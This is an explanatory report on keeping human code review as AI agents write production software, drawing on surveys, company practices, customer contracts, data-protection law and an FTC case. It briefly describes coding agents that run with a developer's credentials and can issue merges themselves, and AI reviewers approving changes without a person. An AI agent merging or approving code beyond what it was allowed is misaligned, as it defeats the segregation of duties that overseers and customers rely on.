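# Keeping human code review when AI writes production software: security, compliance and lost speed

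## What is human code review, and what changes when AI writes the code?

In human code review, a person other than the author of a change to a program reads the change and approves or rejects it before it takes effect. Over the past two decades, most serious software teams adopted some form of the practice, and many made it compulsory. Those teams wrote their code slowly, by hand. AI systems now write much of the code at many software companies, often in minutes, and reading it has become the slow part. Some companies still require a person to approve every change, while others let an AI system approve some or all changes.

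### From request to production

Suppose a company sells payroll software, and a customer asks for a button that lets managers download their team's payslips as a single file. A developer writes the code on a private copy of the program, along with a few tests, which are short programs that try the button and check that it produces the right file. The new code is not yet in production, the live system that customers use.

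When the code seems to work, the developer opens a pull request (some companies call it a merge request), which submits the change for checks and approval before it joins the main code. The pull request contains a description of the change and a "diff", a line-by-line comparison of the old code with the new. A server immediately builds the program with the change included and runs all the old and new automated tests, to check whether the payslip button has broken something else.

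The code's author picks a reviewer, or a tool suggests one. The reviewer inspects the changed lines and comments on them, the author answers or revises, and this repeats until the reviewer accepts or rejects the request (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). In the payslip case, a good reviewer might notice that the code fetches payslips for whatever team number it receives and never checks that the person asking manages that team. The tests still pass because the developer only tried a manager's own team. A hurried reviewer might give a silent approval, meaning one with no written comment. The record of a silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer spent twenty minutes reading the code carefully or didn't read it at all.

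Once a reviewer approves a pull request, the team can merge it, which adds it to the main code. Some companies then release the change to production automatically within minutes, while others release changes in a weekly batch. If the button is faulty, the team can merge a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. A revert removes the fault from the program, but it can't retrieve payslips that the wrong manager has already downloaded.

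Whether a change needs a reviewer's approval depends on the tools. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, accepted a change into its main code only after reviewers had explicitly approved it and an automated check had confirmed that the program still built. Microsoft's review tool at the time, CodeFlow, let developers go ahead without approval, although they too routinely reviewed each other's work.

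### What review was for before AI

Formal code review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan at IBM set out the code inspection, which consisted of planning, an overview, preparation, a meeting, rework and a follow-up. Authors and reviewers met in person to look for defects in the code. Inspections found defects but were cumbersome, and one researcher estimated that scheduling wasted a fifth of the time an inspection took. Open-source projects developed a lighter process of sending changes to a mailing list for others to criticise, and software tools later added some structure. Sadowski and colleagues report that by the mid-2010s Google required review of every change to its main code. More than 25,000 developers were making about 20,000 changes each workday, and each change usually had one reviewer.

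In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched and interviewed 17 people at Microsoft as they reviewed code, sorted 570 review comments by type, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Developers gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code, yet only a small share of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about minor logic errors. In another Microsoft study, cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect. Counting comments probably understates the value of review a little, because one comment about the missing check on payslips matters more than forty about variable names, and programmers may take more care when they expect someone to review their code.

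Reviewers more reliably gained knowledge of the code. Bacchelli and Bird found that review spread understanding through a team, kept people aware of what colleagues were changing, and led to better solutions. If the payslip button fails at night while its author is on holiday, someone else has at least seen how it works.

A common coding style serves the same end. One of Google's first employees, who introduced review there, told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Google introduced review as it moved from research code, written for quick experiments, to code that a product depended on. It later used some reviewers specifically for readability. According to Reid's summary in *Modern code review*, colleagues expected these reviewers to maintain norms.

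Review also ensures that no one person can alter the live system alone. Researchers have paid this purpose less attention, but they do mention it. Greiler writes in *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* that Google reviews code partly to make sure that "no arbitrary code is committed". In *Code review and cooperative pair programming best practice* (2017), a team that made review mandatory for four months reported that nobody could secretly add low-quality "Band-Aid" fixes any longer. The same requirement hinders a dishonest employee, or an intruder who has taken over one developer's account. Auditors use the term "segregation of duties" for the rule that nobody approves their own work. It comes up in the audits behind SOC 2 reports, which assess a service company's safeguards and which business customers widely request.

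A test suite can find some defects and a formatting tool can enforce some of the style, but only a second person can serve this last purpose, by agreeing to the change. That agreement is worth something only if the person was free to refuse.

### What coding agents change

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes and tests a code change with little or no human typing. The payroll developer now describes the button in a sentence or two, and the agent produces the code, the tests and a pull request description.

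Anthropic, which sells an AI coding agent, has published the highest figures for how much code AI writes. In the October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing, the company stated that its model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that its average engineer's daily volume of code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level (Montoro, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, 2026). Anthropic repeated both figures in an amended filing (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it had put Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

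Neither number measures useful work. Montoro points out that Anthropic did not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code reaches production without human edits. In June, when the multiple was eight, Anthropic warned that counting lines almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The figure of 45 should be discounted at least as much. But volume is what matters for a reviewer, who has to read the useless lines too.

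Outside the AI companies, the known figures for AI's share of code are lower and older. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive had put AI's share of the company's code at about 30% in April 2025. It also reported that a study in *Science* had found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Both shares are probably higher now.

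Reading code has not sped up as much as writing it. Review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, which Osmani (2026) calls a happy accident in *Agentic Code Review*. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes her own pull request on a Google team that works with agents. It included a rewritten dashboard and grew too large for any single reviewer to take in. The team split it up, then found that the first piece could not merge without the second, which needed the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week the main code was broken.

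Authors also understand less of what they submit. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026, putting each question to only some of them. Of those asked, 24% said that, at least half the time, they met an author who could not explain or justify a change. Compared with before AI-assisted writing, 49% said this happened more often and 26% said less often. One developer who asked authors why they had not done something differently was told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Only 9% of the people invited took part, so those with a grievance may be overrepresented.

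In the same survey, however, 47% of respondents said that descriptions lacking the needed context had become rarer, while 20% said they had become more common. So written explanations have improved while the authors' own have got worse, presumably because the agent also writes the description. A reviewer can no longer take a clear description as a sign that the author has thought the change through. An author's reputation has also become less useful. One interviewee said that reviewers used to go easier on colleagues whose code typically worked, but that every pull request now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests. They also said they were more likely to withhold approval when in doubt. These are self-reports, and records of their approvals might show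 less caution.

When a person writes code, the reviewer checks that person's reasoning. Osmani argues that an agent's reasoning is usually lost once the code exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. He quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". He proposes having the agent attach a log of what it tried and ruled out. The log would help explain how the code works, but he concedes that it would not show that any person had judged the change worth making.

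Sometimes the only person who looks at the code is the one who prompted the agent, and even they may not. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review at all, and 84% had none by a human. These figures don't show how often businesses skip review, because people can read code without leaving a record and volunteer projects differ from companies with paid staff. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research finding that when people do take part, they are often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code.

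That raises the question of who the author is. The developer who prompted the agent should count as the author, which means somebody else has to review the change. The developer chose the task, steered the agent and wants the change to go through, and a dishonest developer could prompt an agent to write a back door as easily as type one. If the agent counted as the author instead, the developer could approve the payslip button and the company could say that a second party had checked the work, even though one person could once again alter the live system alone.

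### Four arrangements

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that mandatory human review is outdated. He says agents can now serve all its goals more cheaply than people can, and lists those goals as finding defects, enforcing style, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He considers having agents write code while humans check it a dead end, because people wave through code that looks right and the queue still grows.

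The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues give Monperrus at best partial support on knowledge. They agreed by 50% to 28% that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, but split almost evenly on whether it had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the codebase. One interviewee held back from automating his reviews because they were his main way of knowing what was happening in the product. A larger problem is that the list omits the rule that nobody changes the live system alone. Monperrus restores some of that rule by reserving human approval for high-risk changes, novel design choices and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

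Companies have settled on different answers, and most of them fit one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Whose approval a merge needs | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| A human approves every change | A person's, always | Every pull request, at least in principle |
| Humans approve only risky changes | A person's for risky changes, an automated system's for the rest | The risky pull requests |
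| AI approves and humans check afterwards | An AI reviewer's | A sample of changes after the merge, and whatever went wrong |
| No human reads the code | An automated system's | Plans, test results and the behaviour of the product |

A company that requires human approval for every change can still use an AI reviewer, meaning an AI system that comments on pull requests and, where the company allows it, approves them. The AI can review first and catch small faults, but its approval doesn't meet the requirement. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, and Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, take this position.

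Risk tiering means sorting changes by possible harm, so that only the riskier ones need human review. Holkeri (2026), in *Should humans still review all your code?*, describes teams that keep stricter rules for payments, login systems and infrastructure and let lower-risk changes through on automated checks. (He works for Swarmia, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams.) This approach depends on sorting changes correctly. A rule based on size would let the payslip button through without human review because it is only a few dozen lines long, while a rule based on what data the code touches would hold it for a reviewer.

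Auto-approval means letting a change merge when an AI reviewer or other automated system approves it, without a person's approval. Risk tiering uses it for the harmless changes. If AI approves everything and people check afterwards, a fault can reach customers before anyone has looked at the change, and the company relies on noticing quickly and reverting. Osmani expects human reviewers to move towards this sort of sampling and auditing, though he still decides himself whether to merge changes on his own projects.

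StrongDM, a software company, is an extreme case. Its instructions to its agents include the line "Code must not be reviewed by humans." People there still decide what to build and test whether the product does it. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, merges around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading them. Chen puts his effort into detailed plans, which 20 to 30 agents carry out for hours at a time, and an automated gate he built checks the code before each merge. However, he doesn't have a large team or a ten-year-old system to look after.

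## Which companies still require a human reviewer, and why?

In a 2026 survey by LeadDev and Harness, 57% of respondents said their organisation requires a person to review every line of AI-generated code. Few companies have publicly said they have such a rule. Those that publicly defend human review include payment companies, a large bank and a security vendor, and their rules vary in strictness.

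### How common the rule is

LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs conferences for engineering managers, partnered on the survey with Harness, which sells tools for releasing software. Their descriptions of the sample differ. Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026) gives it as 500 engineering leaders, while LeadDev's page for the same survey, Carey's *The State of AI-Driven Software Releases 2026* (2026), gives it as "400+ engineers". A later post, Harness' *AI Is Writing More Code Than Ever* (2026), prints the number as "500424", presumably because someone added a corrected figure of 424 without deleting the old one. The number makes little difference to the result. The job titles matter more, because a manager can know the policy without knowing whether engineers follow it.

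The respondents were probably volunteers from LeadDev's readership, since LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) describes them as engineers "who got in touch". Harness also has a commercial reason to present the rule as both common and painful. It argues that reviewing every line can't keep up with AI, and recommends feature flags, which are switches that keep new code turned off in production until the company is ready. Still, the 57% figure is not implausible.

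The survey is also getting old. LeadDev published these results in April, when 52% of those who could answer said that AI had helped write no more than a quarter of their new code. Only 4% put the share above three-quarters. It is easy to promise that a person will read all the AI-written code when there isn't much of it. By November, *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) was reporting on a study that found verification had not kept pace. LeadDev was still quoting the 57% that month, in *The end of manual code review?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In the same article, Kirill Skrygan, chief executive of JetBrains, predicted that in two years "you would hardly find" an engineering organisation still reviewing code manually. JetBrains sells programming tools and already uses agents for this sort of work in some of its teams, so he is partly predicting the success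 of his own approach.

A self-report can show that a policy exists, or that the respondent believes it does, but not that anyone reads the code. Many of the 57% have probably kept an older rule that every pull request needs a reviewer, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Only 49% of respondents had safeguards specific to AI-generated code, and Harness infers from this that about half of teams still use their pre-AI review process.

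Companies that require a human reviewer seem more likely to have seen review time increase. According to LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), 38% of respondents with this requirement spend more time on review than before, compared with 29% of all respondents. If both percentages come from the same sample, the share among respondents without the requirement is only about 17%.

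Udinmwen (2026), in *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations*, reported a lower figure from another survey, in which a third of security chiefs still relied on manual review before launch. The questions differed, and the two results are compatible because a company can require human review even if its security chief relies mainly on something else.

### Airwallex: "no exceptions"

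Airwallex, which provides business accounts, payments and tools for managing company spending, requires a pull request and a human review for every change. "We make no exceptions, even for code by AI agents," Andy Chow, an engineering director there, said in *How These Tech Teams Ship Faster Without Compromising Quality* (McClure, 2026).

The agents run on AirDev, an internal platform that Airwallex launched in late 2025. An agent reads a task from the company's ticket system, copies the relevant code into an isolated environment, studies how the existing code does similar things, writes the change and submits it. The change goes through the same automated tests and quality checks as a person's work. An engineer then reviews it to see whether it follows existing patterns, handles unusual cases and avoids needless complexity. Airwallex also keeps an audit trail of what each agent changed and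 why.

In AirDev's first two months, Airwallex merged 60 of the agents' changes. In March 2026 it merged over 3,700, or roughly 120 a day. By then it had merged more than 11,000 changes, totaling about 440,000 lines, across over 200 code repositories. Chow estimates that this saved engineers about 20 years of work on repetitive tasks such as updating configurations and adding tests.

Those totals come to about 40 lines per change, which helps explain how the company can keep its rule. Chow says it prefers 120 small changes a day to a few sprawling ones. If each review took fifteen minutes, the March changes would have needed about 925 hours, the work of roughly six full-time people that month. All 11,000 changes would have needed about a year and a half of one person's work, compared with the 20 years saved. At an hour each, they would have needed about six years. The fifteen minutes and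 the hour are guesses, because Airwallex gives no review times, and Chow doesn't say whether his 20 years already allow for reviewing. The comparison would also be less favorable if the agents were building large features instead of doing chores.

Chow offers little evidence that the reviews catch anything. He says Airwallex tracks how often its releases cause failures, but gives no figure. He says the number of merged changes "proved the system works", but that number would rise even faster if reviewers approved everything unread. He also cites an internal survey in which staff rated AirDev 4.2 out of 5, which measures whether engineers like it. The interview appeared on Built In, a jobs site, where employers have an incentive to look good.

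He gives quality as the reason for the rule. So many changes now come from agents, he says, that "you can't afford a separate quality bar" for them. He doesn't mention auditors or customers' data, although his company moves other people's money.

### Other companies that defend human review

Stripe, a payments company, has a similar system and describes its review process more precisely. Its agents, called minions, produce pull requests that contain no human-written code. By March 2026 they were producing over 1,300 a week, all reviewed by humans, according to InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* (2026). According to Stripe's *Minions*, an engineer usually starts an agent from a chat message. If the result looks good, that engineer opens the pull request and asks another Stripe engineer to review it, so the person who approves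 the change is not the person who prompted the agent. Chow says only that "our engineers" review agents' changes at Airwallex, not whether the engineer who set the task can also approve the result.

Stripe says its code moves well over $1 trillion a year and has to meet "regulatory and compliance obligations". It gives these as reasons for building its own agents, but they would be equally good reasons for keeping reviewers. It also calls developers' attention one of its most constrained resources, which is the closest it comes to saying that review slows it down.

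Deutsche Bank is more open about the tradeoff. In *How AI is reshaping the software behind everyday banking*, Reeves (2026), who runs the bank's engineering platforms, writes that the bank never lets developers deploy AI-generated code without review, and that developers remain accountable for every line. "In banking, innovation must always be balanced with control," he says. But he doesn't say that the reviewer must be someone other than the developer, and he reports that AI models now help materially with reviewing. Taken literally, his rule would let developers review their own agents' code, although a bank of that size probably has other rules against it.

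Checkmarx sells tools that scan code for security flaws. Its head of IT and security, Kobi Sivilya, told Smith (2026), in *Inside Checkmarx*, that "an AI agent cannot assume responsibility for the code it produces." He gives the example of an agent writing a login feature that is correct in itself but opens a security gap because it doesn't match how the rest of the system handles logins. A developer has to check that the new code fits the existing system. Checkmarx also scans all code automatically before production. Engineering leaders can override some of the scanner's findings, and the security team sees every exception. Like Reeves, Sivilya holds the developer responsible and doesn't describe a second person approving each change.

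Parsec Automation, which makes software for running factories, is vaguer still. Its technology chief, Bill Rokos, told McClure that its rule for safe releases is "Humans in the loop and good code review." He adds that people review more diligently when they know their mistakes will affect colleagues they work with every day. But he also talks about focusing effort on the right pull requests, which sounds more like tiering review by risk than requiring it for every change.

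Not all companies that hold sensitive data rely mainly on human review. Monzo, a British bank, ships hundreds of changes to production a day. In a talk covered by InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), Monzo's principal engineer Suhail Patel said that writing code was no longer the bottleneck and that the problem was now preserving trust and compliance in a regulated environment. His answer was mostly better automated checks. Anyone who wants to bypass a check has to escalate to several people and formally justify the exception. A second person must also authorise sensitive operations on the live system.

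Engineering Enablement, a newsletter on developer productivity, reports that review time has become the new bottleneck at Monzo and that the company is trying to reduce its drag on productivity. With AI, pull requests per engineer there rose by 10–20% and their average size grew by a similar amount, according to the newsletter, which together means 21–44% more code to review for each engineer.

Zocdoc, which books medical appointments, seems to be moving away from requiring human review. The company writes that "not long ago" it was reasonable to expect thorough human review of every pull request, and that review is now perhaps the slowest step in the day. Holding health data evidently doesn't by itself make a company keep the requirement, and some businesses with sensitive data have looked for ways to let AI approve part of the work.

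### Did Amazon bring in senior sign-off?

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had tightened its rules after a series of outages. According to The Decoder's account of the report, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted change. Amazon already had ordinary code review, so the new rule added a separate approval for AI-assisted work.

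*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents on the company's retail site in one week, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out or see prices. An internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss it. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shop.

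Amazon says the report of new approval requirements is false. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The sign-off rule should not count as an established example, because Amazon's denial is specific and "controlled friction" could mean many things short of a senior engineer approving every AI-assisted change. Amazon does confirm that it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after an interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025. This review controls who can access the live system but doesn't require anyone to read code. Amazon blames the interruption on a user's misconfigured permissions, not on AI.

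### The reasons, and what each would justify

LeadDev attributes the 57% to distrust of AI (42% of respondents), security concerns (38%) and worries about accuracy (35%). These survey labels reveal little about how people argue for the rule.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest source for the arguments themselves. Four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected 31,079 Reddit threads and 7,630 web articles that mentioned code review. They used a language model to discard irrelevant documents, kept those from 2025 and 2026, and drew a random sample of 3,100. Three AI coders then labelled the claims in each document, with a verbatim quotation for each label. One coder looked for ways AI might erode review, one looked for ways it might strengthen review, and one had no slant. The researchers used nearly 5,000 labels to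 build, largely by hand, a diagram of 26 factors and 67 causal links between them.

The diagram maps arguments but doesn't show how many people hold each view. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their sources lean towards early adopters and vendors, that AI may have written some of them, and that people's accounts of their own practice may be wrong. They present the links as hypotheses to test. Together with the companies' statements, though, the diagram shows that the usual reasons for human review support rather different rules.

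Stripe and Checkmarx come closest to saying that they keep human reviewers to protect customers' data, but neither says so outright. Practitioners complain that agents leave real passwords and access keys in the code they write. Some would have humans write any code that touches security, logins or core data, and have a lead engineer check it. These risks are a good reason for humans to review sensitive changes, but a weaker reason to review every change, unless the company doubts that it can tell which ones are sensitive.

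Some companies require human review to satisfy auditors and buyers. Stripe mentions compliance, Deutsche Bank mentions control, and many software companies have made promises to customers about how they change their code. These companies need evidence that a reviewer approved the change. An approval without comments provides that evidence, so the requirement can stay in place even where reviews achieve very little.

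Sivilya and Reeves both rely on human review so that a person answers for the change. One practitioner in the Carnegie Mellon sample argues that banning "the AI did it" as an excuse improves reviews because authors know they own the output. But the person who answers for a change can be its author. Deutsche Bank and Checkmarx both hold the developer accountable, which by itself doesn't require a second reader. Stokel-Walker describes an alternative in which each agent has a defined task, with checks between stages, so that managers can trace where a failure happened. The company would still need a person to take responsibility for the failure.

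Another reason to require human review is to keep staff able to understand the code. "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it," another practitioner writes. Agarwal and colleagues describe a possible vicious circle in which reviewers with too much to read start to skim, so they understand less of the system and become worse at reviewing the next change. Junior engineers also lose the review comments they used to learn from. Unlike the argument about customers' data, this one also applies to ordinary code, because somebody will have to repair that too. But review only helps staff understand the code if they read it closely. A rule that produces more pull requests than they can read would slow the work without giving them that understanding.

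**Distrust of AI reviewers** is one of the five reasons companies still require a human reviewer. Some practitioners report that AI reviewers are particularly good at tracing a security flaw across several files. Others say the tools catch style problems, miss faults that appear only under heavy load, and confidently flag safe code as faulty. Agarwal and colleagues therefore describe the effect of automated review on quality and security as contested. Even so, 28% of respondents in LeadDev's survey used AI for code review, up from 17% in its 2025 survey. This reason is the most likely of the five to weaken as the tools improve. But a better AI reviewer still can't be held responsible for a change, and staff don't learn about their own system from its reviews.

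The practitioners also disagree about whether a review rule should cover every change. "The goal isn't to put human eyes on all the code," one writes, and others favour tiering review by risk. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a review policy can shorten or lengthen the wait for approval, depending on whether it selects changes by risk or holds all of them. This is a plausible hypothesis, but they based it on practitioners' arguments and did not measure waiting times.

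### What companies are shown to do

Airwallex, Stripe and the others describe their own practices, and outsiders can't inspect their private code. Public repositories are the nearest substitute, but their records conflict.

Agarwal and colleagues analysed agent-written pull requests on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of those that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. Developers seem to have become more careful about merging agents' work. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked for it, whereas 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. The researchers found that whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.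 Segregation of duties would require counting the developer as the author, in which case agents' work gets less independent review.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found much less review in a smaller sample. Of 230 agent-written pull requests that projects merged in May and June 2026, 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The share with a reviewer ranged from 87.5% for Cursor to 33.3% for Claude Code, but these percentages are rough because the 230 pull requests were spread over several agents. The gap between 14% and 44% is probably due to the studies using different repositories and definitions of a review.

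Even a company's internal counts can be hard to interpret. Atlassian, which sells software for teams, reports that its AI reviewer cut the number of comments written by humans by 35.6%, and says it doesn't intend the tool to replace human judgement. The AI may have dealt with the small faults first, leaving people less to say, or people may have started reading less closely. It would help to know how often human reviewers reject or substantially change what the agents submit, but the totals from Airwallex and Stripe cover only pull requests that passed review.

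## What do software companies promise customers about changes to their code?

Many software companies promise business customers that somebody reviews code before it goes into production. The promises vary in strictness, and some don't say who the reviewer is. A company can usually rewrite its promise, but it gets into trouble if it stops the reviews without doing so.

### From a questionnaire to a greyed-out button

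Suppose a large employer wants to buy the payroll software. Its security team sends a questionnaire that includes whether a second person reviews every code change. The payroll company answers yes, because its engineers do review everything. The answer may not become part of the contract, but the employer relies on it when deciding to buy.

The employer then signs a main agreement, which covers terms such as price and liability, and a data-processing agreement, which covers the handling of personal data. The data-processing agreement usually has an annex of security measures, which often includes code review. The payroll company's written change management policy repeats the promise in more detail. An administrator enforces the policy with a repository setting, often called branch protection, that blocks a merge until someone other than the author has approved it. An engineer waiting for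 that approval has probably never read the contract.

The company most likely wrote all this down when people still typed the code, and was only describing what it already did. Keeping the promise barely slowed development then, but it slows development a lot now that agents write the code, even though the wording hasn't changed.

Only the repository setting stops a merge. The software developer James Randall points out in *Someone still has to sign it* that a coding agent such as Claude Code runs with the developer's own credentials and can issue a merge command like any other. As of August 2026, he adds, GitHub used a single permission for pushing and merging code, so a company could not let an agent do one without the other. If an administrator relaxes the setting, the contract stays the same and the customer is not told.

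### What the public terms promise

Atlassian (2025) has some of the most detailed terms. For production code and infrastructure changes, it promises "a peer review and green build process requiring multiple reviews". A green build is one that has passed its automated tests. Atlassian also promises to divide responsibility for changes among designated employees, and to send automatic alerts if anyone changes how peer review is enforced. In emergencies, engineers can use a "break glass" procedure, with strict testing and approval after the change.

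"Peer" normally means a colleague. But Atlassian also uses an AI reviewer, and the clause doesn't specify whether the AI's review can count as one of the "multiple reviews". A customer could reasonably expect at least two people to review each change.

Sketch, which makes design software, has a plainer promise in *Security Measures*, an annex to its data-processing agreement: someone from its engineering team will review every change to its code or settings. That is hard to read as anything but a person. But the clause doesn't say that the reviewer must be someone other than the author, so a developer who prompts an agent and then reads the result can meet it without any independent review.

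Cloudflare, which runs network and security services, promised much less. In a 2024 copy of its terms collected by Law Insider, it promised to protect its systems by "employing a code review process", but didn't say who or what would review the code.

Read literally, Cloudflare's clause would let an AI reviewer approve every change. Sketch's clause covers all changes, so it would rule out auto-approval even for a corrected typo. Atlassian's only stated exception is for emergencies, so the company would struggle to introduce risk tiering under its current wording.

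Questionnaires are changing faster than these clauses. Randall says most now have a section on AI, with questions about which models a supplier uses, where data goes and whether source code leaves the company. In his experience, the questions don't cover who typed the code. A supplier can therefore answer the AI section truthfully without mentioning that an AI approves some of its changes, even though this makes its older answer about peer review, a few pages earlier, false.

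### The legal duties behind the promises

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the employer is the "controller" of its staff's data because it decides what the data is for, and the payroll company is a "processor" because it handles the data on the employer's behalf. Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, and requires a contract between them. The contract must commit the processor to the security measures Article 32 requires and let the controller check them, including by audit. Companies draft their agreements around these requirements. For example, Paddle, which handles payments for software companies, cites Article 28(3) as its reason for listing what data the parties process, why and for how long.

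Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the possible harm to people. It also calls for regular testing of whether the measures work. It doesn't mention code review, so a processor that promises review chose that measure itself and could choose another. But the processor must still comply with Article 32 even if it tells customers that its security has become worse. An employer that buys the software has no power to accept inadequate protection on behalf of its staff.

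HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, similarly requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with a software company that handles patients' data for it. The company agrees to use appropriate safeguards, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. It also answers directly to federal regulators under HIPAA's security rule, which requires it to analyse risks and re-evaluate its safeguards when its operations change. Replacing human reviewers with an AI is presumably such a change, so the company should at least record why it thinks patients' data will stay safe.

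Using a coding agent can also bring the AI vendor under these duties. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers from processing protected health information unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum. If a developer gives an agent real patient records to help trace a bug, the company may have broken its obligations before there is any code to review.

### If the reviews stop but the promise stays

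If the payroll company lets an AI reviewer approve small changes and nobody updates the documents, the auditor may be the first outsider to notice. Auditors check a sample of changes for evidence of approval. According to Randall, they expect one named person on the change and a different one on the approval, and they record an exception if nobody is accountable for a change. Customers can read these exceptions in the SOC 2 report. One or two may not matter much, but if auto-approval is routine, the auditor could conclude that the control has failed.

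Until something goes wrong, the employer has lost nothing, so its claim for breach of contract is probably worth little. The employer might still use the breach as grounds to cancel the contract.

A data leak would make the claim more valuable. OpenAI's services agreement, for example, generally excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, but lifts that exclusion if OpenAI breaches its promised security measures. The agreement still caps total liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If the payroll company had similar terms, and the payslip button leaked salaries after a merge without the promised review, the employer could claim for indirect losses too. Its lawyers might also argue that managers who knowingly switched off a promised safeguard had committed wilful misconduct, which would remove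 the cap.

The GDPR also lets people whose data leaks seek compensation, and a processor that has broken its duties can avoid paying only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the damage. Regulators can fine companies up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating Article 28 or 32. A company defending itself would normally argue that human review was not a necessary measure, but that is harder when its own contract lists review among the measures it considered appropriate.

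### The Nomad case

A regulator can also act against a company that misdescribes its security, even if no customer sues. The most relevant case concerns Nomad, which ran a "bridge" for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. Nomad advertised itself as "security-first" and quoted its chief executive in a social media post as saying, "We're secure... period".

In June 2022 Nomad released an update that stopped one of its programs from properly checking whether transfer messages were genuine. On 1 August, hackers began withdrawing other people's money. As word of the method spread, hundreds of near-identical transactions emptied Nomad's cryptocurrency bridge of about $186 million within hours. Users lost more than $100 million.

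In its *Complaint*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Nomad with using development practices that were unfair to consumers and with misrepresenting those practices by claiming, directly or by implication, to develop software securely. Nomad's tests had mostly covered valid messages, not the invalid ones an attacker would send. The tests for the payslip button had the same gap because they covered only a manager's own team.

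Nomad agreed to a proposed settlement without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, it would have to run a security programme, pay for outside assessments for ten years and return about $37.5 million in recovered assets. The order would also bar Nomad from misrepresenting "the extent to which they implement secure software development practices". The settlement includes no fine, but the FTC warns that each violation of a final order can cost up to $51,744.

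In the Nomad case, the FTC treated a description of how a company develops software as a claim that can be false. It also counted implied claims, so a company that writes "peer review" when it means review by an AI should not rely on a literal reading of the phrase. The case is not a precedent for punishing companies that drop human review, because Nomad's main failing in development was poor testing, and its misleading statements were in advertisements, not contracts.

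Months before the theft, an engineer had warned Nomad's chief executive that the rush to release code was preventing proper testing. The FTC's complaint used that warning to show that managers knew about the problem. At a company that had quietly stopped human review, the merge history would provide dated evidence that managers knew.

The FTC has finalised orders against two companies over what they told customers about security, though neither case concerned code review. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the FTC accused Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools, of misrepresenting its data protection in public statements and in contracts with school districts. The FTC finalised that order in June 2026. The other order is against the web host GoDaddy, which advertised "award-winning security" while, the FTC alleged, failing to use multi-factor authentication or monitor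 for threats.

### Who pays when AI-written code fails?

If an agent wrote the faulty payslip button, the payroll company will find it hard to recover the cost from the agent's maker. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for deciding whether the AI's output suits its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Anthropic provides the output "as is", doesn't warrant that it is free of errors, and excludes liability for lost profits and lost data. It caps most other claims at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI's services agreement likewise makes customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs".

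GitHub took the same position in its older terms for Copilot, its coding assistant. They include the sentence "You retain all responsibility for Your Code", according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. These terms cover businesses that licensed Copilot directly before 5 March 2026, according to GitHub's *Customer Terms*.

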